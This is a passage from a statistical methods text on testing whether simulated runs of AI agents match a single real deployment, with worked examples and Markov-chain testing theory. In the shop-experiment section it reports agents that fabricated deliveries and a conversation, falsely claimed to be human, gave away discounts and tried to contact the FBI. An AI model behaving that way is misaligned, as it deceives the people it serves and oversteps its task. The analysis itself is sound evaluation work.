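An operator can separate causes within one agent by holding some components fixed while changing another. On day 90, for example, she saves the memory, the prompt and the exact model version. She starts several copies from this state, half with the old prompt and half with the new one, and gives them all the same probes. AgingBench's paired runs use the same idea, but here the copies start from a memory that formed in real use. The average difference between the two groups estimates how the new prompt affects responses to the probes, but not how it affects customers who react to the agent. The copies have to run while the model is still available, because developers sometimes shut old models down.

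## Comparing one real history with a set of compressed runs

In the invented example, the laboratory copies every operator edit into its twenty compressed runs on the matching day, and the same auditors score the runs and the real history. The real agent's rate of 6.0 percent is still 1.5 points above the runs' average. Two standard tests address different questions, so one gives overwhelming evidence of a difference and the other gives very little, even though both are calculated correctly.

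### Two questions about the same gap

An operator may want to know whether her agent's long-run rate equals the laboratory's average. The agent's average has a standard error of 0.30, and the laboratory's has one of 0.22. The comparison of averages divides the gap by the two errors combined:

(6.0 − 4.5) / √(0.30² + 0.22²) = 4.0

A value this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The agent's long-run rate is almost certainly not 4.5 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the difference is about 0.8 to 2.2 points.

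But most of the compressed runs don't have a rate of 4.5 percent either. Their means have a standard deviation of 1.0, so many of them are a point or more from the average of all twenty. If the laboratory made one more run with the same setup and compared it with the first twenty in this way, the new run would fail the comparison nearly half the time.

The prediction test asks whether the real history could be one more draw from the process that produced the runs:

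(6.0 − 4.5) / (1.0 × √(1 + 1/20)) = 1.46

The 1 under the square root represents the variation of a single new run, and the 1/20 represents the error in the laboratory's average. The analyst compares the result with a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom because the 1.0 is estimated from twenty runs. The p-value is about 0.16, so a faithful simulation would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The 95 percent prediction interval for the next history's average is 2.4 to 6.6 percent, which includes 6.0.

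The prediction question is the right one for checking whether the compressed runs are valid, because the laboratory made them to learn what agents with this setup do, including how much they differ. A single deployment can be unusual without the simulation being wrong. Comparing averages is right for an operator who wants to use 4.5 percent as the figure for her own agent, but she shouldn't use it that way.

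The prediction test assumes that real deployments vary as much as compressed runs do. If the real between-deployment standard deviation were 2.0 and the true averages were equal, the test would still report a mismatch 30 percent of the time. The real deployments would differ from the compressed runs in that case, but in variability rather than average. If the real standard deviation were only 0.5, the test would almost never report a mismatch when the averages were equal, but it would miss differences in average that it should detect. Several real deployments are needed to determine which case applies. The compressed runs probably vary too little if they all share the same simulated customers.

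The real history and the runs must also be the same length. Daily fluctuations affect a 30-day average more than a 180-day one. If the compressed runs fluctuate from day to day as the real agent does, their 30-day averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 instead of 1.0. An analyst with only a month of real data should therefore compare it with the same month of each run.

### The climate dispute of 2007 and 2008

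Climate scientists have one real history of the atmosphere and many simulated ones, and they have argued about which test to use to compare them. Their models predict that greenhouse gases warm the tropical troposphere, the lower layer of the atmosphere, faster than the surface below it. In 2007, David Douglass and three colleagues compared model trends with satellite and balloon measurements and concluded that the two "disagree to a statistically significant extent". Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*, using 49 runs of 19 models.

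The runs covered the 252 months from January 1979 to December 1999. The lower troposphere warmed by an average of 0.215 °C per decade across the 19 models, with a standard deviation of 0.092 between models. Two research groups, RSS and UAH, processed the satellite measurements differently and obtained different observed trends.

Douglass and his colleagues divided the gap between model average and observation by the standard error of the model average alone:

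d* = (model average − observed trend) / (s/√19), where s is the standard deviation between models.

This treats the observed trend as if it contained no chance variation. But the tropics warm and cool by chance every few years with El Niño, and a warm spell near the end of a 21-year record raises its trend. Santer and colleagues estimated the standard error of the observed trend from the fluctuations around it, using the AR(1) formula for effective sample size. The autocorrelation of 0.884 between months in the RSS record reduced 252 months to about 16 independent ones. They then added this error to the denominator:

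d₁* = (model average − observed trend) / √(s²/19 + SE²), where SE is the standard error of the observed trend.

The last column below applies the prediction test to the same published figures.

| Satellite record | Trend (°C per decade) | Standard error | d* | d₁* | Prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.166 | 0.132 | 2.25 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| UAH | 0.060 | 0.138 | 7.16 | 1.11 | 1.6 |

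Values beyond about 2 indicate a significant difference, so only d* indicates one. To show that d* was at fault, Santer and colleagues generated artificial series from a single AR(1) process and treated one as the observations and the rest as models. A test at the 5 percent level should have found a difference in about 5 percent of cases. The Douglass test did so in 65 percent of cases with 19 series and in 84 percent with 100.

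More simulations made the test worse because they shrink the denominator of d* towards zero, while the single real record stays as far from the average as chance put it. In the invented example, d* is 1.5/0.22, or about 6.7, and the test would reject a perfectly faithful set of twenty runs about two times in three.

The formula for d₁* has the same form as the comparison of averages that gave 4.0 for the agent. It works for the climate question because fluctuations within one climate record account for most of the chance variation in its trend. One Japanese model produced trends between 0.042 and 0.371 in five runs with identical physics. The standard deviation of these trends is 0.14, close to the standard error of 0.13 estimated from the RSS record alone. In the agent example, the standard deviation between runs is 1.0, but the standard error estimated from within the record is only 0.30.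 Most of the variation between agents comes from lasting differences that can't be estimated from a single record, so an analyst who used d₁* here would greatly understate that variation.

The disagreement was also partly about measurement. Santer and colleagues ran a stricter test on the difference between surface and tropospheric temperature, which cancels much of their shared El Niño variation. With four estimates of surface temperature, d₁* ranged from 0.12 to 0.75 using RSS data, but from 2.68 to 3.52 using UAH data. The corrected formula therefore still showed a mismatch with one of the two satellite records. An agent's history has the same problem if two auditing teams would score it differently.

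### Ranking the real history among the runs

The prediction test assumes that run means follow a normal distribution, which twenty runs can't confirm. A rank test doesn't need this assumption. If the real history is another draw from the laboratory's process, its average is equally likely to take any of the 21 places when the analyst sorts all 21 averages. It has a 1/21 chance of being the highest and a 2/21 chance, or 0.095, of being either the highest or the lowest.

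Suppose one of the twenty runs averaged more than 6.0 percent. The real agent then ranks second highest, and the two-sided p-value is 2 × 2/21, or 0.19, which is close to the 0.16 from the prediction test. Even if the agent had ranked highest, the p-value would have been 0.095, so a two-sided test with twenty runs can never be significant at the 5 percent level. The laboratory needs 39 runs, because 2/40 is 0.05. If the operator decided before seeing the data that only a higher rate would matter, 19 runs would be enough.

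The rank test does not account for how far the real history lies beyond the runs. Rates of 8 percent and 80 percent would both give a p-value of 0.095 if no run exceeded them. The prediction test gives 0.003 for 8 percent, but this depends on the normal distribution being accurate far into its tails, where the laboratory has no data. With only twenty runs, reporting both p-values seems sensible.

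Testing several features requires many more runs. An analyst who separately tests the level, trend, variability and event rate has four chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent false-alarm rate equally among the four tests leaves 1.25 percent for each, and a two-sided rank test then needs 159 runs.

### What is missing when there is only one run

With a single compressed run, the rank test's p-value is always 1, because the real history must be either the higher or the lower of the two. The prediction test can't be done at all, because it needs a standard deviation between runs, which takes at least two runs to calculate. Yet published long simulations often have only one run per condition, since each run is slow and expensive.

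*Emergence World* reports five simulated worlds, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. All ten agents survived in the worlds run by Claude and by Gemini, none survived in those run by Grok and by GPT-5-mini, and three survived in a world that mixed the models. The researchers ran each configuration several times and say that the overall pattern was the same. But they give numbers for only one representative run of each, so readers can't tell whether three survivors is typical of the mixed world. The researchers make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

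Recording thousands of actions in one world does not make up for having few worlds. Agents running on Grok broke explicit rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own world but in only 0.44 percent (10 of 2,277) in the mixed world. Treating those 2,277 actions as independent would give an interval of about 0.2 to 0.7 percent. But one agent committed nine of the ten violations, and it ran in only one mixed world, with one set of neighbours. The drop may well be real, but the interval can't be used to predict how the agent would have behaved in a second mixed world.

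Resampling the agents has a similar weakness. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days in the lives of ten people and compared their method with four simpler ones, running each method once. Exact repeats stayed at roughly 1 to 3 percent of actions with their method but reached about 35 to 60 percent in later weeks with most of the others. They calculated 95 percent intervals by resampling the ten simulated people, and they state that these intervals leave out variation between independent runs.

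As a hypothetical example, suppose the ten people in a run have scores with a standard deviation of 1.0 around the run's average, and events in their shared world shift all ten scores together by another 1.0 from run to run. Resampling the ten people gives a standard error of 0.30, but the average of a single run would typically differ from the average over many runs by about 1.05. The gap in repetition is large enough that it would probably remain after accounting for this variation between runs, but smaller differences between the methods, such as a consistency score of 52.1 against 52.9, might reverse in a second run.

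More runs may also be affordable. Gong and colleagues estimate that seven simulated days cost $6.83. If the cost grew in proportion to time, a 60-day run would cost about $60, and twenty such runs would cost about $1,200.

### Comparing whole curves

A test that compares averages can miss a difference in trend. In the earlier variant, where the agent's rate climbs from 3 to 9 percent, the prediction test again gives 1.46, even if every compressed run stays flat. Over the last 30 days alone, the agent averages 8.5 percent. If the runs average 4.5 percent over those days, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, the test gives 3.3.

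The analyst could have looked at any of six months. Dividing the 5 percent among six tests raises the cut-off from 2.1 to about 2.9, which is still below 3.3.

Many analysts instead plot the runs as a shaded band and check whether the real curve leaves it. If the band spans the lowest to the highest of 39 runs in each week, the real curve has a 5 percent chance of falling outside it in any given week, even when the runs reproduce the real process faithfully. Over 26 independent weeks, the chance of falling outside at least once would be 74 percent. Real weeks resemble each other, which lowers that chance, but it stays well above 5 percent.

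A simultaneous envelope fixes the error rate for the whole curve. Statisticians use such envelopes to compare the positions of trees in a forest with those in simulated forests. For an agent with twenty compressed runs, one version works like this:

1. Average the scores by week in the real history and in each run, which gives 21 curves.
2. For each week, calculate the mean and standard deviation across all 21.
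3. For each curve, divide its distance from the mean in each week by that week's standard deviation, ignoring the sign. Call the largest result M.
4. Rank the 21 values of M. If the real history has the largest, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.
5. To draw the envelope, take the largest M among the twenty compressed runs, multiply it by each week's standard deviation, and add and subtract the result from the mean.

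If the runs are faithful, the real curve has a 1 in 21 chance of leaving this envelope at any point. Step 2 has to include the real history. Otherwise the mean would follow the compressed runs a little more closely than the real one, and the real curve would look extreme too often.

Twenty runs are enough here because M counts deviations in both directions, whereas the two-sided rank test of averages needed 39. Ranking single averages by their distance from the overall mean would also take only twenty runs, but if the run means are skewed, nearly all of that test's false alarms would be on one side.

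The maximum works well for finding short, sharp departures but not small ones that last for months. For slow drift, the analyst can fit a line to each of the 21 curves and rank the slopes. She has to choose the statistic before looking at the curves, because picking whichever one makes the real history stand out would bring back the false alarms.

### Fitting simulated time to calendar time

A laboratory that doesn't know how many simulated sessions correspond to a real day may be tempted to stretch the simulated curves to fit the real one.

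Suppose that an agent's error rate rises by 1 point every 100 sessions in the compressed runs, while the real agent's rate rises by 3 points in 180 days. The curves match perfectly if 180 days contain 300 sessions. They would match just as well if the real rate had risen by 1 point over 100 sessions or by 9 points over 900. Because the conversion from sessions to days is chosen to make the curves match, the match is no evidence that the compressed runs drift at the right speed. If the deployment log showed five sessions a day, the 180 days would contain 900 sessions and the compressed runs would predict a rise of 9 points, so the real agent would be drifting a third as fast as predicted.

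Fitting a single number can't make every feature of the runs match the real history, so the remaining features can be used to test the simulation. Suppose the scores in the runs have an autocorrelation of 0.9 from one session to the next, once the trend is removed. With 300 sessions in 180 days, this is equivalent to about 0.84 from one day to the next. If the real agent's daily autocorrelation is 0.6, its bad spells fade faster than the simulation predicts, even though the trends match.

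Fitting also invalidates the rank test, because the analyst has adjusted the time axis to suit the real history but not any of the runs. She can fix this by giving every run the same treatment, in which she takes it out, stretches its time axis to fit the others, and records the remaining misfit. The rank of the real history's misfit is then a valid test of the curve's shape, but not of its speed. A simpler fix is to fit the conversion on the first 60 days and test it on the remaining 120. A conversion based on 60 days is rough, so she has to carry its error into the prediction.

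*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps fitting and testing separate in this way. The customers in its vending-machine simulator are based on six months of sales records from a commercial vending company. For the test, Shi and colleagues re-estimated everything they take from the data using only records from before the final eight weeks, then simulated those eight weeks of sales 100 times for 67 real machines.

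Simulated total sales came within 0.7 percent of the real total, but mostly because errors for individual machines and weeks cancelled out. The absolute errors for single machines in single weeks added up to 47 percent of sales, compared with 56 percent from carrying forward each machine's last four weeks. The test also used reference prices and neutral weather. Shi and colleagues assumed the customers' sensitivity to price and acknowledge that they did not validate it. An agent that runs the machines chooses prices, so its results depend on that untested assumption.

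### Why passing the test is not a match

The real agent passes the prediction test at 6.0 percent, but it would also have passed at 2.5 or 6.5 percent. In the climate case, a satellite record with no warming would have given a d₁* of about 1.6, so it would also have counted as consistent with models that show warming of 0.215 °C per decade. Careless laboratory work makes the test even easier to pass. If the compressed runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 1.0, the agent's statistic would fall from 1.46 to 0.73, even though the runs would be less useful.

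To show a match, the analyst has to reverse the burden of proof by assuming that the mismatch is at least as large as some margin and testing whether the data rule that out. The usual procedure for this equivalence test, which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing drugs, is to run two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each direction. This amounts to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

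The equivalence margin should come from the decision that depends on the simulation. If an operator would deploy the agent at any rate up to 6.5 percent and the simulation predicts 4.5 percent, the prediction can be up to 2.0 points too low without changing her decision. She has to set the margin before seeing the history, because almost any result would count as equivalent under a wide enough margin.

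| Difference under test | Estimate | Standard error | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent's long-run rate minus the laboratory's average | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| Average rate of all such deployments minus the laboratory's average | 1.5 | 1.02 | −0.3 to 3.3 |

The second row again assumes that real deployments vary as much as compressed runs. Neither interval fits within a margin of 2.0 points, so the operator can't claim equivalence for her own agent or for agents like it. With a margin of 2.5 points, the first interval fits, and her agent's rate would be close enough to the laboratory's average for her purposes even though it is clearly different.

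The second interval extends 1.8 points on either side of the estimate. Even if the real agent had averaged exactly 4.5 percent, the interval would have run from −1.8 to 1.8, so the test could not have shown equivalence within 1.5 points. Only more deployments would change this, and the number required depends on the equivalence margin. Another year of data from the same agent or a thousand more compressed runs would hardly help.

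If only a higher real rate would cause harm, the operator needs just one of the two tests, which checks whether the upper end of the interval is below her margin. Here the upper end is 3.3 points, which is above a margin of 2.0 points.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Two projects come close to being simulated and real versions of the same task. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered stock by email and set prices. Later in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs (Backlund and Petersson's company) reported on a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic presented the shop as a way to see how the simulated research carries over to the physical world.

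The best model in the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. Two of the five failed to make money, and the worst ended with $476. In the shortest run, the agent treated undelivered orders as delivered, decided to close the business after about 18 simulated days, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

The real shop lost money. Its agent sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discount codes to staff who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. It invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and then claimed for a day to be a human who would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

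The loss alone is not evidence of a mismatch, because two of the best model's five simulated runs also failed to make money. A formal test would have to account for the following differences.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 |
| Repetitions | Five runs per model | One business, later with several sites |
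| Customers | A daily sales formula | Mostly Anthropic staff, who bargained by chat |
| Physical work | A simulated assistant | People |
| Length | Up to 2,000 messages, so the number of days varies | Months of calendar time |
| Main result | Net worth at the end | Net value over time and weekly profit margin |

Any one of these rows could explain a difference in profit. Even if everything else matched, the number of repetitions would be a problem. With five runs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a rank test is 2/6, or 0.33, and a prediction test would need a gap of three standard deviations. The runs also varied so much that three standard deviations would cover almost any result a small shop could have. Runs in Vending-Bench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, last a simulated year, according to Shi and colleagues, which makes them easier to compare with calendar time.

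The real setup kept changing too. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, a customer database, an inventory list showing what each item had cost, a second agent acting as chief executive, and new machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases because the changes continued throughout. A compressed run meant to match this history would need the date of every change.

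The kinds of failure are easier to compare than the profits. False beliefs about deliveries and suppliers appeared in both the real and simulated shops, which is some evidence that the simulation captures a real weakness. Customers in the real shop did great damage by talking the agent into discounts. This could not happen in *Vending-Bench*, where a formula determines sales and customers never speak, so more runs would not remove the mismatch.

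Anyone who added bargaining customers to a simulator would still have to decide how persistent to make them. The agent gave fewer unwise discounts in the second phase partly because of better prompts, but Anthropic adds that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. The company then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters use the agent, and they found new ways to get things for free.

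## Testing the transitions between behaviours in a single history

Two agents can have the same number of bad days even if one recovers by the next morning and the other stays bad for most of a week. Comparing their averages would miss this difference, so an analyst has to look at how each agent moves from one kind of day to the next.

In a variant of the invented example, suppose the analyst labels a day compliant if its score is below 7 percent, borderline from 7 to 8.5 percent, and departing above that. If the scores are normally distributed with mean 6.0 and standard deviation 2.0, about 70 percent of days are compliant, 20 percent borderline and 10 percent departing. Suppose the compressed runs have the same share of days in each category but a different pattern from day to day.

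| Today | Process | Compliant tomorrow | Borderline tomorrow | Departing tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Real agent | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Compliant | Compressed runs | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Borderline | Real agent | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| Borderline | Compressed runs | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Departing | Real agent | 28% | 8% | 64% |
| Departing | Compressed runs | 56% | 16% | 28% |

These numbers come from the following rule. Each night the real agent has a 60 percent chance of keeping its state. Otherwise it draws a new state at random in the proportions 70, 20 and 10, and may draw the same one again. The compressed runs follow the same rule, but with a 20 percent chance of keeping the state. Both processes average 18 departing days in 180. The real agent has them in six or seven spells averaging 2.8 days, and the compressed runs have them in 13 spells averaging 1.4 days. About a quarter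 of the real agent's departing spells last four days or more, compared with one in fifty in the compressed runs.

Language models do show some persistence of this kind. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) recorded whether hallucination, refusal or sycophancy was present at each step of a conversation, and counted transitions to estimate the probabilities of moving between present and absent. It then added the probability of staying present to the probability of staying absent. This sum is 1 if the past has no influence, and it was generally above 1 for the open models tested. The corresponding sum in the table above is 1.4 for the compressed runs and 2.2 for the real agent.

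### Markov chains and mixing times

A Markov chain is a process in which tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's state, not on earlier states. The table contains two such chains, and each chain's three rows form its transition matrix. The stationary distribution is the set of long-run shares, which one more step leaves unchanged. For example, the real agent's share of compliant days after one more step is still 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.70.

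The mixing time is the number of steps after which a chain's starting state has little effect on its probabilities. By convention, this means the probabilities are within 0.25 of the long-run shares in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The real agent's chance of departing is 64, 42 and 29 percent one, two and three days after a departing day. The long-run share is 10 percent, so the distance falls from 0.54 to 0.32 to 0.19, and the mixing time is three days. The compressed runs have a mixing time of one day.

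### Comparing one sequence with a known chain

In identity testing, the analyst knows the reference chain exactly and has one long sequence from an unknown chain. She can't restart the unknown chain or choose its first state. The test should accept if the two chains are identical and reject if they differ by more than a tolerance ε. It may give either answer for smaller, nonzero differences. Theorists ask how long the sequence must be for the test to be reliable for any unknown chain.

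*Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) was the first paper to study this problem for a single sequence. Its distance between two chains measures how quickly their histories become distinguishable. The distance is based on a sum over all possible histories of a given length, where each history contributes the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two chains. This sum is 1 if the chains are identical, and it approaches 0 as they become easy to tell apart. In the long run, each extra day multiplies the sum by a constant ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries √(P(i,j) × Q(i,j)), where P and Q are the transition matrices. The distance is 1 − ρ.

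In the example, ρ is about 0.975 and the distance is 0.025. The overlap between the two sets of histories halves every 27 days and falls to about 0.01 after 180 days. An analyst who knew both matrices and had to decide which one produced the 180-day record would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Identity testing is harder because the analyst knows only one of the matrices.

Daskalakis and colleagues' test needs a sequence of about d/ε steps, where d is the number of states, plus a term for the reference chain's hitting time, the longest average time the chain takes to get from one state to another. They also prove that no test can work with far fewer than about d/ε steps. But both chains must be symmetric, meaning that a move from compliant to departing is as likely as the reverse. A symmetric chain that can reach all its states spends equal time in each, so the agent would have to be departing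 on a third of its days.

They also point out that no test can detect a difference between chains in states the sequence never reaches. Suppose two chains have seven states, with four in one closed group and three in another. If the chains differ only in the group of four and the sequence starts in the group of three, no record will reveal the difference, however long it is. An agent locked into one lasting habit poses the same problem.

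*Testing Markov Chains without Hitting* (2019) removed the hitting time from the required length by analysing groups of states that are well connected internally and almost cut off from the rest. The length became d/ε⁴, which is much longer when ε is small.

*Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (Fried and Wolfer, 2021) keeps the same distance but assumes reversibility instead of symmetry. In a reversible chain, moves from compliant to departing are as frequent in the long run as moves back, even if the agent spends more time in one state than the other. Both chains in the example are reversible. A chain is not reversible if the agent slides from compliant to borderline to departing and its operator then resets it to compliant, because the agent goes round this cycle in only one direction.

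Their result also requires each of the unknown chain's long-run shares to be within a fraction ε/2 of the reference chain's. In the example, the real agent's share of departing days would have to be between 9.87 and 10.13 percent. An estimate of that share from a 180-day record has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, which is too large to check this condition.

Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, instead use the largest total variation distance between corresponding rows of the two matrices. In the example, this is 0.36, from the row for departing days. Their reference chain must be ergodic, meaning that after some fixed number of steps it could be in any state, wherever it started. They assume only that the unknown chain has the same states.

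If the analyst includes the day of the week in the state, the reference is no longer ergodic, because only Tuesday can follow Monday. *On the α-lazy version of Markov chains in estimation and testing problems* (2021) extends the result to such chains by using a slowed-down copy of the chain that sometimes stays in its current state.

In the table, π* is the long-run share of the reference chain's rarest state. The lengths leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

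| Result | Distance | Assumptions | Required length | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | 1 − ρ | Both chains symmetric | d/ε + hitting time | Does not apply |
| Fried and Wolfer | 1 − ρ | Both reversible, with nearly equal shares | 1/(π*ε⁴) | 24 million days |
| Wolfer and Kontorovich | Largest row difference | Reference ergodic | (1/π*) × max(√d/ε², mixing time) | 134 days |

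The figure of 24 million days comes from the bound Fried and Wolfer could prove, and a good test probably needs far fewer. They note that knowing an upper limit T on both chains' mixing times would reduce the required length to about Td/ε and remove the condition on the shares. If T is three days, that is about 360 days. But an operator rarely knows such a limit for her own agent, because a half-year record may not show the agent's slowest changes.

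### Why the unknown chain's properties don't matter

Wolfer and Kontorovich's required length depends only on the reference chain, which is convenient because the unknown chain's properties are what the analyst lacks. Their test works in two stages:

1. Count the visits to each state. If any count differs from the number the reference predicts by more than half, reject.
2. For each state, collect the states that came immediately after it. In a Markov chain these are independent draws from one row of the matrix, so an ordinary test for independent data can compare them with the reference row. Reject if any row fails.

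The reference in the example predicts 18 departing days, so the first stage accepts any number from 9 to 27. An agent that matched the compressed runs would fall outside that range roughly one time in fifteen, and the more persistent real agent about one time in four. An agent that got stuck in one state for months would almost certainly fall outside it. The test therefore doesn't require knowing how slowly the unknown chain moves, because it rejects a chain that is too slow to provide enough visits.

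In the second stage, 11 or 12 of the real agent's 18 departing days would typically lead to another departing day, while the reference predicts 5. Transitions out of departing days are the most informative, but only one in ten of the agent's days is a departing day. *Learning and Testing Irreducible Markov Chains via the k-cover Time* (Chan, Ding and Li, 2020) expresses the required history length as the time a chain takes to visit every state a given number of times. The average wait between visits to a state is one divided by the share of time the chain spends there, so the rarest state usually determines the required length.

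The next table shows how Wolfer and Kontorovich's formula responds to changes in the example.

| Change to the example | Length from the formula, in days |
|---|---|
| None | 134 |
| Largest row difference of 0.18 instead of 0.36 | 535 |
| Rarest state on 1 percent of days instead of 10 | 1,340 |
| Reference mixing time of 60 days instead of 1 | 600 |

Only the ratios between these figures are meaningful. For a 5 percent error probability, the logarithmic factor alone raises 134 to about 680. The full formula also contains a constant whose value the paper doesn't give, so nobody can use it to plan a deployment. For some reference chains, the paper proves that no test can improve on √d/(π*ε²) by more than constants and logarithms, so any test for those chains depends on the rarest state in this way.

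These lengths have to cover the worst possible unknown chain. An analyst who checks the record every day and stops when the evidence is strong enough can expect to finish sooner if the real chain is very different from the reference. Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, show that the average length of such a test is about log(1/α)/D when the false-alarm probability α is small. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real row from the reference row, averaged over states according to the share of time the real agent spends in each. For each state, the divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the real transition probability to the reference one, taken over the real agent's transitions.

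In the example, D is 0.102 and the formula gives 29 days at the 5 percent level. If the real agent had a 40 percent chance of keeping its state instead of 60 percent, the formula would give 118 days. Both figures are rough because the formula becomes accurate only as α approaches zero.

### How well agents fit the theory

An agent's daily labels are unlikely to form a Markov chain by themselves. If the agent saves a faulty note on a day that the auditors label compliant, it is more likely to depart from compliance the next day than it is after other compliant days, so the label omits information that helps predict the next one. Adding the agent's whole memory to the state would restore the Markov property, but the memory's text hardly ever repeats exactly, so the agent would almost never visit the same state twice.

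A coarse summary, such as whether a known faulty note is present, is more practical. This doubles the number of states from three to six. If the rarest state occurs on 2 percent of days, Wolfer and Kontorovich's formula gives about 950 days instead of 134.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to records of agents' actions, checks whether yesterday's state helps predict tomorrow's once today's is known. It uses the Akaike criterion to compare the fitted chain with a second-order chain, whose probabilities depend on the last two states. With three states, the second-order chain has 12 more free parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 12 to be preferred. The paper reports that the check has high power in simulations, but in a single 180-day history the real agent would go from departing to borderline only once or twice, which is almost no evidence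 about what usually happens next.

The theory also assumes that the reference transition matrix is known exactly, but the laboratory has to estimate it. Sampling error is the smaller problem, because twenty runs of 180 days contain about 360 departing days, enough to estimate the 28 percent chance of departing again to within two or three percentage points. The larger problem is that the runs may differ in their transition probabilities as well as in their averages. If they do, the pooled matrix describes no single run, and even a faithful run can fail a test of whether its transition matrix equals the pooled one.

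*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) shows one way to measure this variation. It pooled agents' tool calls from ten simulated worlds to estimate a chain of actions, then re-estimated it separately for each world to get standard deviations. It left out transitions from states with fewer than 20 visits. Under that rule, an analyst would need about 200 days of the invented agent's history to include its departing state.

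One response is to test whether the real chain is close enough to the reference, rather than identical to it. Chan and colleagues give a history length of about d/(π*(ε₂ − ε₁)²) for accepting differences up to ε₁ and rejecting those above ε₂, plus the time needed to visit every state once. With ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.36, the main term is about 440 days. The guarantee then depends on how often the unknown chain visits its states, as well as on the reference.

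Sethi and colleagues allow a set of reference chains. If the laboratory accepted any chance up to 40 percent of staying in the same state, the closest acceptable chain would determine the length, and their formula would give 113 days instead of 29.

The transition probabilities can also change during the deployment. A change in how often a behaviour occurs can then look like persistence, just as it can raise the autocorrelation. If a check finds drift, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the data before pooling the counts.

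Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, build such divisions into their model by treating a social-media feed as a Markov chain whose transition matrix is fixed within a batch of time but can change between batches. They test the feed's total difference from a reference feed over all batches. For an agent, each batch could be the period between two operator edits, but a 30-day batch of the invented history would contain only about three departing days.

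### Simulating the test from the compressed runs

The laboratory can avoid most of these assumptions by using its runs to find out how much a transition statistic varies when nothing is wrong. With twenty runs and one real history, the steps are:

1. Fix the labels before looking at the real history, and count the moves N(i,j) from each state i to each state j in all 21 histories.
2. Set one history aside. Pool the counts from the other twenty and convert them to probabilities q(i,j).
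3. Convert the counts of the history set aside to probabilities p(i,j), and calculate G = 2 Σ N(i,j) × log(p(i,j)/q(i,j)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every history, and rank the 21 values of G. As with the simultaneous envelope, the p-value is 0.048 if the real history has the largest.

If the days formed a Markov chain with an exactly known matrix, the standard chi-square cut-off for G would be 12.6. G would average about 43 for the real agent in the example. But it would average about 15 for a laboratory run that happened to have a 40 percent chance of keeping its state, so a test using this cut-off would often reject one of the laboratory's own runs. The ranking allows for such differences because it treats all 21 histories alike. It remains valid if memory breaks the Markov property, or if the transition probabilities change after operator edits that the laboratory copies into its runs.

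Differences in level also affect G. In the main version of the invented example, where the averages are 6.0 and 4.5, the real agent would have more departing days than the runs, so G could be large even if persistence were the same. To test persistence alone, the analyst can label the worst tenth of each history's own days as departing and the next fifth as borderline. Every history then has the same share of days in each category, and only the order of the days can differ.

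The result still depends on how much real time each simulated day represents. If each represented three real days, the real agent's chance of keeping its state without a redraw would be 0.6³, or about 0.22, per simulated day, which is close to the compressed runs' 0.2.

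## Pooling a few deployments in a hierarchical model

Most of the comparisons so far were between one real history and twenty compressed runs, and some had to assume that real deployments differ from each other as much as the runs do. An operator with a few deployments can begin to check that assumption. Suppose the operator in the invented example has run two more agents with the same setup for 180 days. The three agents average 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0 percent, so their mean is 6.0 percent and the standard deviation between them is 1.0 percentage point. She wants to know each agent's long-run rate and the average rate of all agents with this setup. The laboratory estimate of that average is 4.5 percent.

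### Full pooling, separate analysis and partial pooling

Full pooling joins the three histories into one record of 540 days. These carry as much information as 135 independent days, which gives a standard error of 2.0/√135, or 0.17. But the agents have lasting differences, and the average of three such agents typically differs from the general average by 1.0/√3, or 0.58. Full pooling therefore understates the error by a factor of more than three.

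Tests of agents that operate computers face the same problem. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that a bootstrap that resamples only single attempts greatly understates uncertainty, because it ignores differences between scenarios and between computer configurations. The paper instead resamples scenarios, then configurations within them, then attempts. An analyst of deployments could similarly resample whole agents and then blocks of days, although three agents are too few for this to work well.

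Analyzing each agent separately ignores the data from the others. This is reasonable for an agent with a long record, but it gives a very uncertain estimate for an agent that started last month and no estimate for a fourth agent.

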